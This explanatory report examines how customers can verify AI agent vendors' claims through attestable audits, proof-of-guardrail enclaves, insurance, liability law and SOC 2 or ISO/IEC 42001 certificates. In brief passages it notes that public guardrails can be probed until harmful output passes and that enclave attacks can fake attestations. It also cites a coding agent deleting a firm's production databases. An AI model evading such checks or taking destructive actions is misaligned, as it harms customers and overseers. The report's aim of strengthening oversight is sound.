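Zhou calls the work of renewing certificates negligible. An agent with ten tools that each change weekly needs about 520 new signatures a year, and each signature takes less than 100 microseconds. But the scheme also requires a person or organisation to authorise every change. At ten minutes per change, a person would spend about 87 hours a year on reviews. Zhou suggests automatic renewal and certificates that accept any minor version of a tool. These would save most of that time, but they would also let a harmful update through if the supplier labelled it as minor.

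### Audits inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can also protect the assessment itself. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran safety and performance tests inside an enclave. The model's owner sends the model and the auditor sends the test questions, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the tests and signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test. It then publishes the statement in a transparency log, which outsiders can check. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, each answer comes with proof that the model with that score produced it.

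This would solve two problems with ordinary assessments. A vendor couldn't prepare for questions it never saw, and it couldn't send the assessor a more careful version of its agent than it gives its customers.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit in the enclave's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, and gave toxic answers about as often. The table compares the cost and speed of producing text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

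| Where the model ran | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor, which is much better suited to AI. The enclave itself roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished system on graphics processors with their own secure mode could cost as little as five times the normal price. Vendors might accept that for a few thousand test questions, but few would pay it for every customer conversation.

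### Proof that a guardrail ran

It takes less work to prove only that one safeguard was running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this for guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's inputs, answers or actions and block those that break a rule. The guardrail's code has to be public. The developer places the guardrail in an enclave, which takes its fingerprint, and then loads the private agent behind it. All of the agent's input and output has to pass through the guardrail. For each answer, the enclave signs a statement containing the guardrail's fingerprint and a hash of the question and answer. The customer can check this statement without seeing the agent's instructions.

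Jin and colleagues tried to cheat by changing a line of the guardrail, a byte of the signed statement, or the answer, and verification caught every attempt. Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25% to 38% slower, and each signed statement took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, at about $140 a month instead of about $8. A vendor that handles thousands of refunds could easily afford that.

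Even with a valid proof, the retailer wouldn't know whether an answer was safe. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material in the researchers' test. Because the code is public, a dishonest developer can also practise against it until harmful answers get through. In these experiments, the language models, including Llama Guard 3, ran on other companies' servers. The enclave proved which code called them, but the customer still had to trust those servers. Jin and colleagues write that nobody should advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety. They want experts to agree on which guardrails are good enough, since few customers could judge that for themselves.

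### Who the customer still has to trust

All these techniques show only which software ran. If the assessor approved a configuration that pays refunds to anyone who claims to be a lawyer, the hardware will still confirm that the approved configuration is running. Even with a well-chosen configuration, the agent's behaviour can vary, because language models can respond differently to the same input. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that verifying what an agent is with a credential can't guarantee how it will behave.

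The customer therefore depends on whoever approved the configuration, so all the doubts about assessors that vendors choose and pay apply here too. A technical proof can make matters worse if it makes a careless approval look mathematically certain.

The customer also has to trust the company behind the secure hardware, whose protections can be broken. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone with access to the machine places a device between the memory and the rest of the computer. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail can extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. With these keys an attacker can run AI software without protection on Nvidia processors while the attestation still shows it as protected. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way current chips encrypt memory, and says that a full repair requires new hardware. It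 adds that guarded data centres are harder to attack because the device has to be installed by hand.

The vendor is the party most likely to cheat the retailer. If the vendor keeps the servers in its own office, it has the physical access it needs to cheat, and its attestations deserve much less trust than those from a large cloud company's data centre. In the cloud, the retailer has to trust the cloud company instead, which is usually reasonable because the cloud company has little to gain from helping one small vendor lie about a billing agent. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that customers can choose which result to believe. But this puts the model and the test questions in several places, and a flaw in any one of those places could leak both.

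### Why use these proofs, and why they are rare

If the vendor let the retailer's engineers inspect its servers, the retailer would need little of this. The main reason to use secure hardware is that vendors want to keep their agents secret. The instructions and tools may be most of what a small vendor has to sell, and a customer might hire a competitor next year. The vendor may also hold other customers' data. Zhou offers a version of the certificate for such cases that lets an agent prove its tools match the certified list without revealing all of them. Checking this version takes about 14 milliseconds instead of a tenth of a millisecond, a difference no customer would notice.

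Few companies are close to using any of this. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations give their agents separate identities. Another 45.6% let agents share access keys, so a customer can't tell which agent did something or block one without blocking the rest. The survey also reviewed ten standards and guidance documents and rated only one as ready for use. That one identifies a running process but doesn't guarantee what the process will do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also lists standards for agent identity among the infrastructure that is still missing.

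A credential is also useless if the customer has never heard of its issuer. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open who should decide which issuers to trust and under what law. They suggest adapting the EU's official lists of trusted issuers, which were designed for people and companies.

Businesses are making faster progress on a separate problem, proving that an agent has permission to act for someone. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure logins, describes work by Mastercard, Google and others on agents that shop for people. He wants every agent to have a verifiable identity, limits set by the person it acts for, and an authorisation that this person can withdraw. A shop could then confirm that a customer allowed an agent to spend €100, but it would still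 not know whether anyone had tested the agent.

Until more of this is on the market, the retailer can ask for a simple substitute. The assessor prints the hash of the tested configuration in its report, and the vendor sends a signed statement with the new hash and a list of changes whenever it releases a new version. This is only a self-declaration, because no hardware confirms it, but if the statement is false, the retailer has a signed and dated record of it.

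## Putting money and legal liability behind the claim

A signed record of a vendor's false statement helps the retailer only if somebody then has to pay. Even before anything goes wrong, the retailer can also learn something from a promise to pay.

Suppose a vendor offers to repay a retailer for every improper refund the vendor's agent makes. A careful vendor's agent makes $10,000 of these a year, and a careless vendor's agent makes $200,000. If the retailer will pay an extra $50,000 a year for the promise, the careful vendor gains $40,000 by offering it and the careless one loses $150,000. As with Spence's diplomas, only the better party has a reason to take part. Here the failures themselves create the difference in cost, so the retailer can learn from the promise even if nobody can inspect the agent well.

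The retailer still has to notice the improper refunds, and the vendor has to be able to pay for them. A start-up that may be insolvent within a year loses little by promising to pay, because it may have no money left when the retailer makes a claim.

### Warranties, indemnities, credits and insurance

A warranty is a promise about the product, such as that the agent will pay no refund above €200 without approval. An indemnity is a promise to cover particular losses, typically claims by outsiders, such as a householder who sues the retailer because the agent revealed her address. A service credit is a discount on the vendor's fee when the service misses a target. With liability insurance, an insurer pays claims against the vendor in return for a premium. Terms vary, but these are common ones:

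| Promise | Who pays | Usual limit | Common exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The vendor | The contract's general cap, often one year's fees | Lost profits; faults in other companies' models or tools |
| Indemnity | The vendor | The general cap or a higher one of its own | Claims of a kind the contract doesn't list; misuse by the customer |
| Service credit | The vendor, through a lower bill | A share of the monthly fee | All other losses, if the contract makes credits the only remedy |
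| Liability insurance | The insurer, above a deductible that the vendor pays | The policy limit, often shared by all claims in a year | Deliberate wrongdoing; faults the vendor knew about; sometimes AI |

Service credits are the weakest of these. If the retailer pays $5,000 a month and the credit is 10%, the vendor loses $500 for a month in which its agent gave away $40,000. Yet Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* that software customers typically get some credits and nothing more. His co-founder Rune Kvist adds that agent developers sometimes offer guarantees from their own funds, which may be too small to honour them. (The podcast's host has invested in AIUC.)

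GARP, an association of risk managers, describes a product from Armilla in which a vendor guarantees its AI's performance and a group of reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) backs the guarantee financially. Armilla sells liability cover separately.

When a third party backs a vendor's promise with money, the promise is more likely to be kept, but it can be weaker evidence that the vendor is careful. If an insurer repays the improper refunds, promising to cover them costs the careless vendor only its deductible and premium instead of $150,000. The retailer therefore has to ask how the insurer set the premium.

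### What AIUC-1 insurance covers

AIUC-1 tests are meant to help insurers price cover for AI agents. Insurers normally set prices from years of past claims, which don't exist for these agents. Dattani's approach is to use test results to estimate how often an agent will fail, and insurers' experience of data leaks and lawsuits to estimate what each failure will cost.

Suppose an agent reveals a customer's address in one test out of 1,000, and each leak costs $2,000. The insurer would expect 100 leaks in 100,000 conversations, costing $200,000 in total. But if only 1% of real conversations are as difficult as the tests, and the agent never leaks an address in the rest, the insurer should expect one leak, costing $2,000. The insurer needs to know how closely the tests resemble real use, and it can only guess until claims come in. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy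 with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, reports that he expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects data.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and a platform for building voice agents, was the first company with such a policy. ElevenLabs (2026) announced it on 11 February. Its agents went through 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories. The announcement doesn't include the number of failures.

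According to TBPN Digest, the policy covers leaked data, unauthorised advice and invented answers that cause financial loss. Buyers name the three to five risks that worry them most, and established insurers carry the risk. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't name the insurer or give the limit, premium, deductible or exclusions, and it leaves unclear who can claim. Customers who build agents on the platform are "up to 75% of the way towards certification", so they still have to get their own agents certified. A retailer whose voice agent runs on ElevenLabs may therefore not be insured.

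Stan (2026) writes in a press report, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, that customers of a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers do business. But Lovable (2026) doesn't mention insurance in its own announcement of the certificate, and ElevenLabs describes insurance as something that certification makes possible. A customer who is told that an agent is "certified and insured" should ask for the policy and check whether it names the customer as an insured party or only protects the vendor.

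The founders' comments also help show how much AIUC loses when a certified agent causes harm. Dattani says AIUC will act as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers pay for the damage, and AIUC's pay depends on their profit. If AIUC stood to earn $20,000 on a policy and the agent caused a $1 million loss, the insurer would pay the million and AIUC would lose up to $20,000. Kvist broadly agreed with the host that certification costs five or six figures a year, so the fee could easily exceed what AIUC loses on the policy.

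Most of the pressure on AIUC to certify carefully therefore comes from the insurers. Kvist points out that they would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. The threat is serious, but it depends on insurers noticing weak certificates in time, and they have claims data only for the agents they insure.

### When a premium is informative

Suppose an insurer expects to pay out $10,000 a year for a careful vendor and $100,000 for a careless one. If it has equal numbers of each and can't tell them apart, it has to charge every vendor at least $55,000 to cover its payouts. As in Akerlof's market, many careful vendors then go without insurance, so an insured vendor is more likely to be careless than an uninsured one.

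If the insurer can tell the two vendors apart, it might charge the careful one $15,000 and the careless one $130,000. The retailer could then learn a lot from the premium, but nothing from the fact that a vendor is insured, since both can get a policy. When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that its prices would reflect how safe each system is. AIUC doesn't appear to have published prices that show how much they vary with safety.

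A retailer that wants to judge a vendor by its insurance premium should ask what the vendor pays per million dollars of cover and which safeguards changed the price, because a low premium may only mean that the policy has a small limit or excludes the main risks. Premiums also rise with the vendor's number of customers, so they are best compared between vendors of similar size.

### How other insurers treat AI in 2026

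Most companies' existing insurance policies don't mention AI. Rosanes reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. The insurer Chubb warns in *Key questions to ask your insurance broker* (2026) that incidents involving AI are already causing claims on several policies at once and disagreements over what the policies mean.

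Some losses may not be covered by any policy. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that a cyber policy typically pays after a security incident or a breach of personal data, so it would not usually cover a loss caused by a chatbot inventing a fact. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, gives the example of PocketOS, a software company that lost its production databases in April 2026 when a coding agent deleted them. If no intruder was involved, an insurer could argue that there was no security incident. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that cyber insurers have started to revise their policies because agents make it less clear what counts as a hack.

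Other insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to limit what they pay for AI claims, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global. By November, AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Many of the general liability exclusions use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is unrelated to the ISO in ISO/IEC 42001.

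Specialists are selling cover to fill the gaps. In November the cyber insurer Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026). CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). Armilla offers up to $25 million through Lloyd's, and its policy specifically covers wrong decisions by agents and failures to pass a case to a human. The Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, says separate AI policies are still new and that insurers often extend cover with careful limits and higher premiums. AgentInsured (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the market, found no specialist AI insurer based in Europe as of April, so a European retailer's vendor may have to buy cover abroad.

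Even specialist insurance can be hard to claim on. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot made up. According to The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*, Armilla said its policy would have covered that case if the chatbot had performed far below expectations. So if an agent is expected to get 5% of answers wrong, and it does, the policy might not pay for any of those errors.

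### A $1 million cap and a $5 million loss

Suppose the billing agent has a 2% chance each year of causing the retailer a $5 million loss, for example by revealing thousands of addresses. The vendor's contract caps its liability at $1 million. If that happens, the retailer recovers at most $1 million from the vendor and bears at least $4 million of the loss.

The cap also gives the vendor less reason to be careful. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000 a year, of which the vendor bears 0.02 × $1 million = $20,000. A safeguard that costs $30,000 a year and halves the risk would save $50,000 in expected losses, so it is worth installing. But it would save the vendor only $10,000, so a vendor that looks only at its own costs won't install it.

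Insurance can weaken the incentive further. With a $1 million policy and a $100,000 deductible, the vendor's expected loss is $2,000 a year, and the safeguard would reduce that by $1,000. The vendor would install it only if the insurer cut the premium by at least $29,000 or refused to insure the agent without it. The retailer could also pay for the safeguard, since halving the risk would save the retailer $40,000 a year in expected losses above the cap.

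This retailer may not get the full $1 million from the insurer either, because a flaw in an agent can affect every customer that uses it. If ten retailers each lose $5 million and the policy has one $1 million limit for the year, the insurer pays them an average of $100,000 each. The vendor then owes each of them another $900,000 under its contracts, or $9 million in total, which could bankrupt it.

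The payout also depends on how the policy defines a claim. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan point out that if an AI tool repeats the same mistake, the losses could count as one claim, with a single limit and deductible, or as many separate claims. Suppose the $5 million consists of 50 losses of $100,000. As one claim, they exceed the $1 million limit. As 50 claims, each is well below the limit, but the vendor pays a $100,000 deductible on each, so the insurer pays nothing.

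### TRUSTe's missed reviews

Contracts and insurance protect only their parties and anyone they name, but the law on deception applies more widely. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use it against a vendor that displays a certificate it never earned, or a certifier that misdescribes the checks it performs.

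TRUSTe, whose privacy seals Edelman studied, is the best-known certifier to face such a case. It told the public that it reviewed certified websites every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The agency also objected that some client websites still described TRUSTe as a non-profit, although it had become for-profit in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its reviews or its status.

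This comes to less than $200 for each missed review. If each review would have cost $300 in staff time, TRUSTe saved money by skipping them, before counting its legal costs and the damage to its reputation. A repeat offence would be more expensive, because a company that breaks an FTC order can face penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation.

The FTC only had to show that TRUSTe had promised yearly reviews and hadn't done them, which is much easier than proving that any of the websites mistreated its visitors. A regulator could check a certifier's promise of "quarterly retests" in the same way, but would find it hard to show that a promise of "rigorous oversight" had been broken.

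Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so the retailer would have to sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation, or under a state's consumer law if that law protects businesses.

### The breast implants TÜV Rheinland approved

Suing a certifier is harder, as women with faulty breast implants discovered. The French company PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. EU law required an outside body to approve PIP's quality system, and the company hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. By the time French authorities took the implants off the market in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had them.

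TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never examined the implants or the company's business records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it too was a victim of PIP's fraud.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in another case in 2020 it held that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court in Toulon found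 TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in 2021, eleven years after the implants left the market.

If a duty like the one in the 2017 ruling applied to AI agents, an assessor that had seen unexplained payments would have to investigate them, but one that never asked for the payment records might escape liability. The EU has since required medical-device certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Customers of AI vendors can't count on a comparable duty, because the patients could point to a law that required certification to protect them, whereas certificates such as AIUC-1 are voluntary.

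### Who may rely on a report

In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for carelessness to a lender who had relied on a balance sheet they approved without noticing that the company was insolvent. Judge Cardozo feared that auditors would otherwise face liability "for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The accountants could still be liable for fraud, which included approving accounts they had no genuine basis to believe. If the allegations about Delve's auditors were true, the distinction between carelessness and fraud could matter to customers who relied on their reports.

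Many states now go further and let a limited group sue if the accountant knew the client would pass the report on to them. Accountants therefore try to keep the group small. A SOC 2 report normally contains a paragraph restricting its use to the vendor, its customers and other specified parties. Some firms also make readers sign a letter accepting that the accountant owes them no duty. The contract between assessor and vendor often caps the assessor's liability, sometimes at the amount of the fee.

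Assessors have a fair argument for these clauses. If each of a vendor's 200 customers could claim $5 million from a firm that charges $20,000 for an audit, the firm would have to charge far more or stop offering the service. But the clauses also leave the assessor with very little to lose from a careless report except its reputation. A large customer can ask the assessor for a reliance letter, which accepts a duty to that customer up to an agreed sum. An assessor that signs one for $1 million has more to lose from a careless report than one that insists nobody may rely on its work.

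Certifiers may find it harder to disclaim liability for public seals. In *Hanberry v Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping magazine's seal. A California appeal court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation. The publisher had not made or sold the shoes, but it had used the seal to encourage people to buy. An AI certifier that supplies badges for vendors' websites is in a similar position, though a court may be less sympathetic to business customers than to a shopper.

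### State laws that reward following a framework

Some US states protect companies that follow a recognised framework. Most of these laws deal with data breaches:

- Ohio (2018), Utah (2021) and Iowa (2023) give companies a defence against certain lawsuits over a breach if they had a written security programme that reasonably followed a framework such as ISO 27001.
- Connecticut (2021) and Texas (2025) only rule out punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant. The Texas law covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

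A company doesn't need a certificate to use these defences, but one would help it show that it followed the framework. The defences wouldn't help the billing vendor if its agent paid refunds to the wrong people, because that is not a data breach. Ohio's defence also applies only to tort claims, meaning claims for wrongs other than breach of contract, so it wouldn't weaken a warranty in the retailer's contract.

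Texas also has a defence specifically for AI, in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can avoid liability under that law if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as adversarial testing. An internal review also counts if the company substantially follows the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology or a similar one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence doesn't affect lawsuits by customers.

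Colorado's 2024 AI Act included a defence for companies that found and fixed a violation while following that framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026 amid calls to rewrite it. Older guides still list the defence, but it may not apply under the current statute.

This kind of defence can reward vendors for writing policies without improving their security. Suppose a vendor expects to pay $100,000 a year in damages for data breaches. It could write a full set of policies for $40,000, or spend $150,000 on controls that prevent most of the breaches. If courts accept the policies as proof that it followed the framework, the vendor saves $60,000 by writing them and leaving its systems unchanged. Its customers suffer as many breaches as before and can no longer recover their losses.

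The details of a law can reduce this danger. In Ohio the company must also comply with its written programme, so a victim can try to show that nobody followed it. A company in Utah loses the defence if it knew of a threat and didn't act in reasonable time. The Texas AI defence rewards companies for looking for their own violations, which takes more than having a set of policies.

Dattani made a related objection to SB 813, a California bill that would have given legal protection to AI companies that met an approved private standard. He argued that it didn't force companies to take responsibility for the risks they create, and warned against safe harbours with "too many free passes". He sells liability insurance, so he has an interest in keeping companies liable, but the $100,000 example supports his argument. If a certificate cancels the damages, the vendor has less reason to prevent the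 harm, and the customer loses the protection it would most need if the certificate was wrong.

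## Reading a vendor's certificate before relying on it

The online shop that wants an agent to pay refunds should start with the quick checks, so that it doesn't read 80 pages about a product it isn't buying. The steps below work for both certificates and SOC 2 reports.

| Step | Bad sign | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the certificate in the issuer's register | A website badge with no certificate or report behind it | Whether it covers the refund agent |
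| 2. Check the assessor's accreditation or licence | Accreditation for a different standard | Whether the assessor did this job carefully |
| 3. Match the scope to the product | "Our AI is certified", with no product named | Whether the product works well |
| 4. Check dates and versions | The vendor can't name the version tested | What has changed since |
| 5. Read the exceptions and exclusions | Repeated failures of an important control, with no repair | Failures that the assessor's sample missed |
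| 6. List the controls left to the customer | None, although the customer configures the agent | Whether the customer's own staff carry them out |
| 7. Ask for what is missing | A summary in place of the report | Whether the vendor's answers are true |

The shop can then decide whether to buy, and on what terms.

### Confirming that the certificate exists

*The Currency of Credibility* (Ramaley, 2021) describes how companies forged ISO quality certificates during the 2020 pandemic to sell protective equipment and ventilators to governments. Anyone can copy a certificate or a badge, so a customer should look for the original record.

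ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* recommends checking an ISO certificate in CertSearch, a worldwide database, or asking the certification or accreditation body directly. The database shows whether a certificate is valid and whether its issuer is accredited for that particular standard, according to *IAF CertSearch*, an announcement from UKAS, the UK's accreditation body. A certifier accredited for quality management may not be accredited for AI management. CertSearch lists only accredited certificates, so a certificate missing from it may be unaccredited rather than fake. The shop can settle this by contacting the certifier, using contact details it has found for itself.

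For a SOC 2 report, the shop can ask the accounting firm whether it signed the document. The STAR registry lists AIUC-1 trustmarks, and the Cloud Security Alliance says the registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the joint certification from the AICPA and AIUC is still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. A vendor that already advertises the certification should be able to show that it took part in the pilot.

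Vague wording can suggest a certification that a vendor or product doesn't have. Aguardic's *ISO 42001 in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of MasterControl, a software company that has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and described the platform behind a new AI tool as developed "in alignment with" the standard. That wording leaves unclear whether the audit covered the tool. "SOC 2 compliant" is also a marketing phrase, because accountants don't use the term "compliance" in SOC 2 examinations.

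### Judging the assessor

The shop should check the assessor's accreditation status on the date of the report. Sensiba, for example, moved from provisional to full accreditation for AIUC-1 in November 2026, so any report it signed in October came from a provisionally accredited auditor. That is a reason to ask who reviewed the work, though it doesn't make the report wrong.

Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes software companies that promise SOC 2 results in weeks or even hours. A Type 2 report must cover months of operation, so nobody can honestly produce one from scratch in a few days. A Type 1 report can be quicker, but a few hours would leave little time for any examination.

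A short gap between the end of the period and the signature is less suspicious, because an auditor that tested throughout the period might need little time at the end. A long delay may mean that the vendor was slow to supply evidence. CBIZ, a consulting firm that works with an accounting firm that performs these examinations, analysed 193 reports for its *2024 SOC Benchmark Report* (2024). Of these, 73 were SOC 2 reports and the rest were SOC 1 reports, which cover controls over financial reporting. The gap averaged 70 days and ranged from 2 to 215.

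Identical wording is easiest to spot by comparing two reports from the same audit firm on different vendors. Identical test results across many companies, as alleged in the Delve case, are a reason to reject the reports. A shop with only one report can cover the vendor's name and ask whether the description would fit any software company. It should also count the tests in which the auditor only asked staff whether a control worked. The accountants quoted in *Journal of Accountancy* warn that rushed reports rely too heavily on asking staff. Some of these accountants work for competitors of the cheap providers, but asking staff is also the weakest form of test under the PCAOB standard.

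### Matching the scope, version and dates

Most SOC 2 reports are confidential, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published one. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the design of security controls on METR's testing platform as of 1 August 2025. The accountants signed it four and a half months later, on 16 December. They did not examine the areas where developers try out new code, or the controls of Amazon's cloud service, which hosts the platform.

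Towards the end of the report, METR discloses that it has since replaced its main internal software, Vivaria, with Inspect Action. A reader who stops at the accountants' favourable opinion would miss this. METR also reports no significant incidents since August. It was right to disclose the change, and nothing in the report suggests poor security, but an AI developer that wants to send METR confidential information should ask whether the change affected any of the controls.

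Aguardic, which sells AI governance software, says an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can cover a whole organisation, a product line or only certain features. It calls organisation-wide certificates rare and feature-only ones very common, but gives no counts. A vendor can truthfully say "our AI is certified" when the audit covered only a tool that summarises documents. Even if the certificate's scope names the refund agent, it may exclude instructions and tools that the shop adds.

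If the vendor has changed the agent since the assessment, the shop should ask the assessor, not just the vendor, whether the change matters. Under *Reports, Remediation and Reassessment*, from UMass Chan Medical School's AI Assurance Lab, the lab decides whether a system needs a limited reassessment or a new full one after an applicant fixes a problem. Some vendors instead send a "bridge letter", which is only management's own declaration that nothing important has changed since the report.

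### Exceptions, exclusions and the customer's own duties

An exception alone is not a reason to reject a vendor. CBIZ found exceptions in 54.9% of its reports, but only 10.9% had a qualified opinion. The most common exceptions involved missing business approvals or reviews, the controls the shop cares about most. The shop should look at how often the control failed, what the vendor did about it, and whether anyone tested the fix.

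Pivot Point Security, a security consultancy, notes that a report without exceptions can raise doubts about how rigorous the audit was. But 45% of CBIZ's reports had none, so a clean report is only a weak warning sign. CBIZ is more concerned about reports with eight to ten exceptions and an unqualified opinion, because auditors don't have to explain why they considered the failures acceptable.

The shop should also look for controls that never had to operate. If no refund went above $100 during the period, the auditor had no approvals to test. CBIZ points out that auditors no longer have to modify their opinion when most controls under a criterion never had to operate.

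Exclusions can be harder to notice. Only 13.7% of the SOC 2 reports covered processing integrity, the category closest to checking whether an agent pays the right refund. Of the reports that mentioned suppliers, 96% left all of them out of the examination. The shop may therefore need a separate report on the company that supplies the agent's model.

The SOC 2 reports listed an average of 8.9 controls for customers to carry out. For the refund agent, these controls might include removing former employees' access to the approval screen. METR's report lists none, which CBIZ would normally treat as a reason to ask questions. A plausible explanation is that only METR's own staff operate its platform, but that would not explain a missing list for a refund agent that the shop configures itself.

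### Asking for what is missing

Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for an AI sales agent describes the tests and their scope but gives no details of the findings. It refers readers to the SOC 2 report for an outside assessment of how the company handles weaknesses. A vendor has a good reason not to publish unrepaired flaws, but it can still let a serious customer read the findings under a confidentiality agreement, or at least disclose how many serious flaws remain open.

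Aguardic suggests asking for examples of the vendor's ordinary records with secrets removed, such as the approval of a new model version or the review of a change to the agent's instructions. A vendor that does this work regularly should find an example quickly. One example doesn't prove that the vendor follows the procedure every time, so the shop should choose which month the example comes from.

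### Two vendors of refund agents

Suppose two invented vendors, Alder and Birch, each offer the shop a refund agent that needs an employee's approval above $100.

Alder sends an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which CertSearch shows as valid. Its scope is "the AI management system for product search and recommendations", and Alder launched the refund agent after the audit. The shop can conclude that Alder has a working system for managing its search tools. The certificate doesn't show whether Alder manages the refund agent just as well or a separate team runs it without any risk assessment.

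Birch sends a certificate for the refund agent itself, issued in March 2026, with a full report. The assessor ran 800 tests while the agent used version 4 of its underlying model. In August, Birch switched to version 5. The report lists two exceptions:

- In 1 of 200 privacy tests, the agent gave a customer details of someone else's order. Birch added a filter, but nobody has tested it on new cases.
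- Of 60 approvals that the assessor sampled, 4 came from a login shared by three employees.

One leak in 200 tests is a failure rate of 0.5%, with a 95% upper bound of about 2.4%. If the agent had 400 conversations a day as difficult as the tests, it would leak about two orders a day, and possibly nine. Because the three employees share a login, Birch couldn't tell which of them had approved a refund to a friend. The shop can conclude that the March version passed most of its tests and had these two weaknesses, but version 5 may be better or worse.

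Birch has given the shop more useful evidence, even though Alder's certificate has no visible flaws. Neither document is enough to let an agent start paying refunds. The shop could send these questions and ask for these terms:

| Gap | Question | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Alder: the scope omits the agent | Who manages the refund agent's risks, and may we see the risk assessment? | Alder adds the agent to the scope by its next audit, or the shop may leave without a fee |
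| Alder: no evidence of testing | May an assessor of our choice test a copy? | The agent goes live only after it passes agreed tests |
| Birch: new model | Which tests did you repeat on version 5, and what were the results? | The assessor retests before launch, and Birch gives 30 days' notice of later model changes |
| Birch: leaked order | What caused the leak, and has the filter faced new cases? | Birch reports any leak within 24 hours and indemnifies the shop against customers' claims |
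| Birch: shared login | Does every approver now have a separate login? | Birch bans shared logins and sends the approval log every month |

A promise to extend an audit next June doesn't protect anyone before then. Until the evidence arrives, the shop can set the limit to zero, so that its own staff approve every refund. On these facts, it should start with Birch, pay for a retest if necessary, and raise the limit only when the results are good.

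The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) applies to banks and other financial firms in the EU when a supplier's computing services support a critical or important function. The firm may use certificates and audit reports, but must not rely on them alone over time. It has to make sure that they cover the systems and key controls it has identified, that they aren't obsolete, and that the assessor is competent and tested whether the key controls worked. Its contract must let it request changes to their scope and carry out its own audits.

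A bank could not use Alder's certificate for a critical refund service under these rules, because its scope excludes the agent. Birch's certificate would probably be obsolete until someone retested the new model. A SOC 2 Type 1 report wouldn't be enough either, since the accountant doesn't test whether the controls worked. The shop isn't subject to the regulation but can copy its conditions.

### How much checking is worth the cost

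A check is worth its cost if it is likely enough to reveal a fault that would have caused a large loss. Suppose the shop would spend $1,000 in staff time to read a vendor's evidence properly, or $30,000 to commission its own audit. The table shows the probability of preventing the loss at which each check breaks even.

| Agent | Possible loss | Break-even chance for reading | Break-even chance for an audit |
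|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant, whose replies an employee checks and sends | $2,000 | 50% | Never worth it |
| Refund agent that pays up to $100 by itself | $40,000 | 2.5% | 75% |
| Agent with authority to pay suppliers from the company's account | $1 million | 0.1% | 3% |

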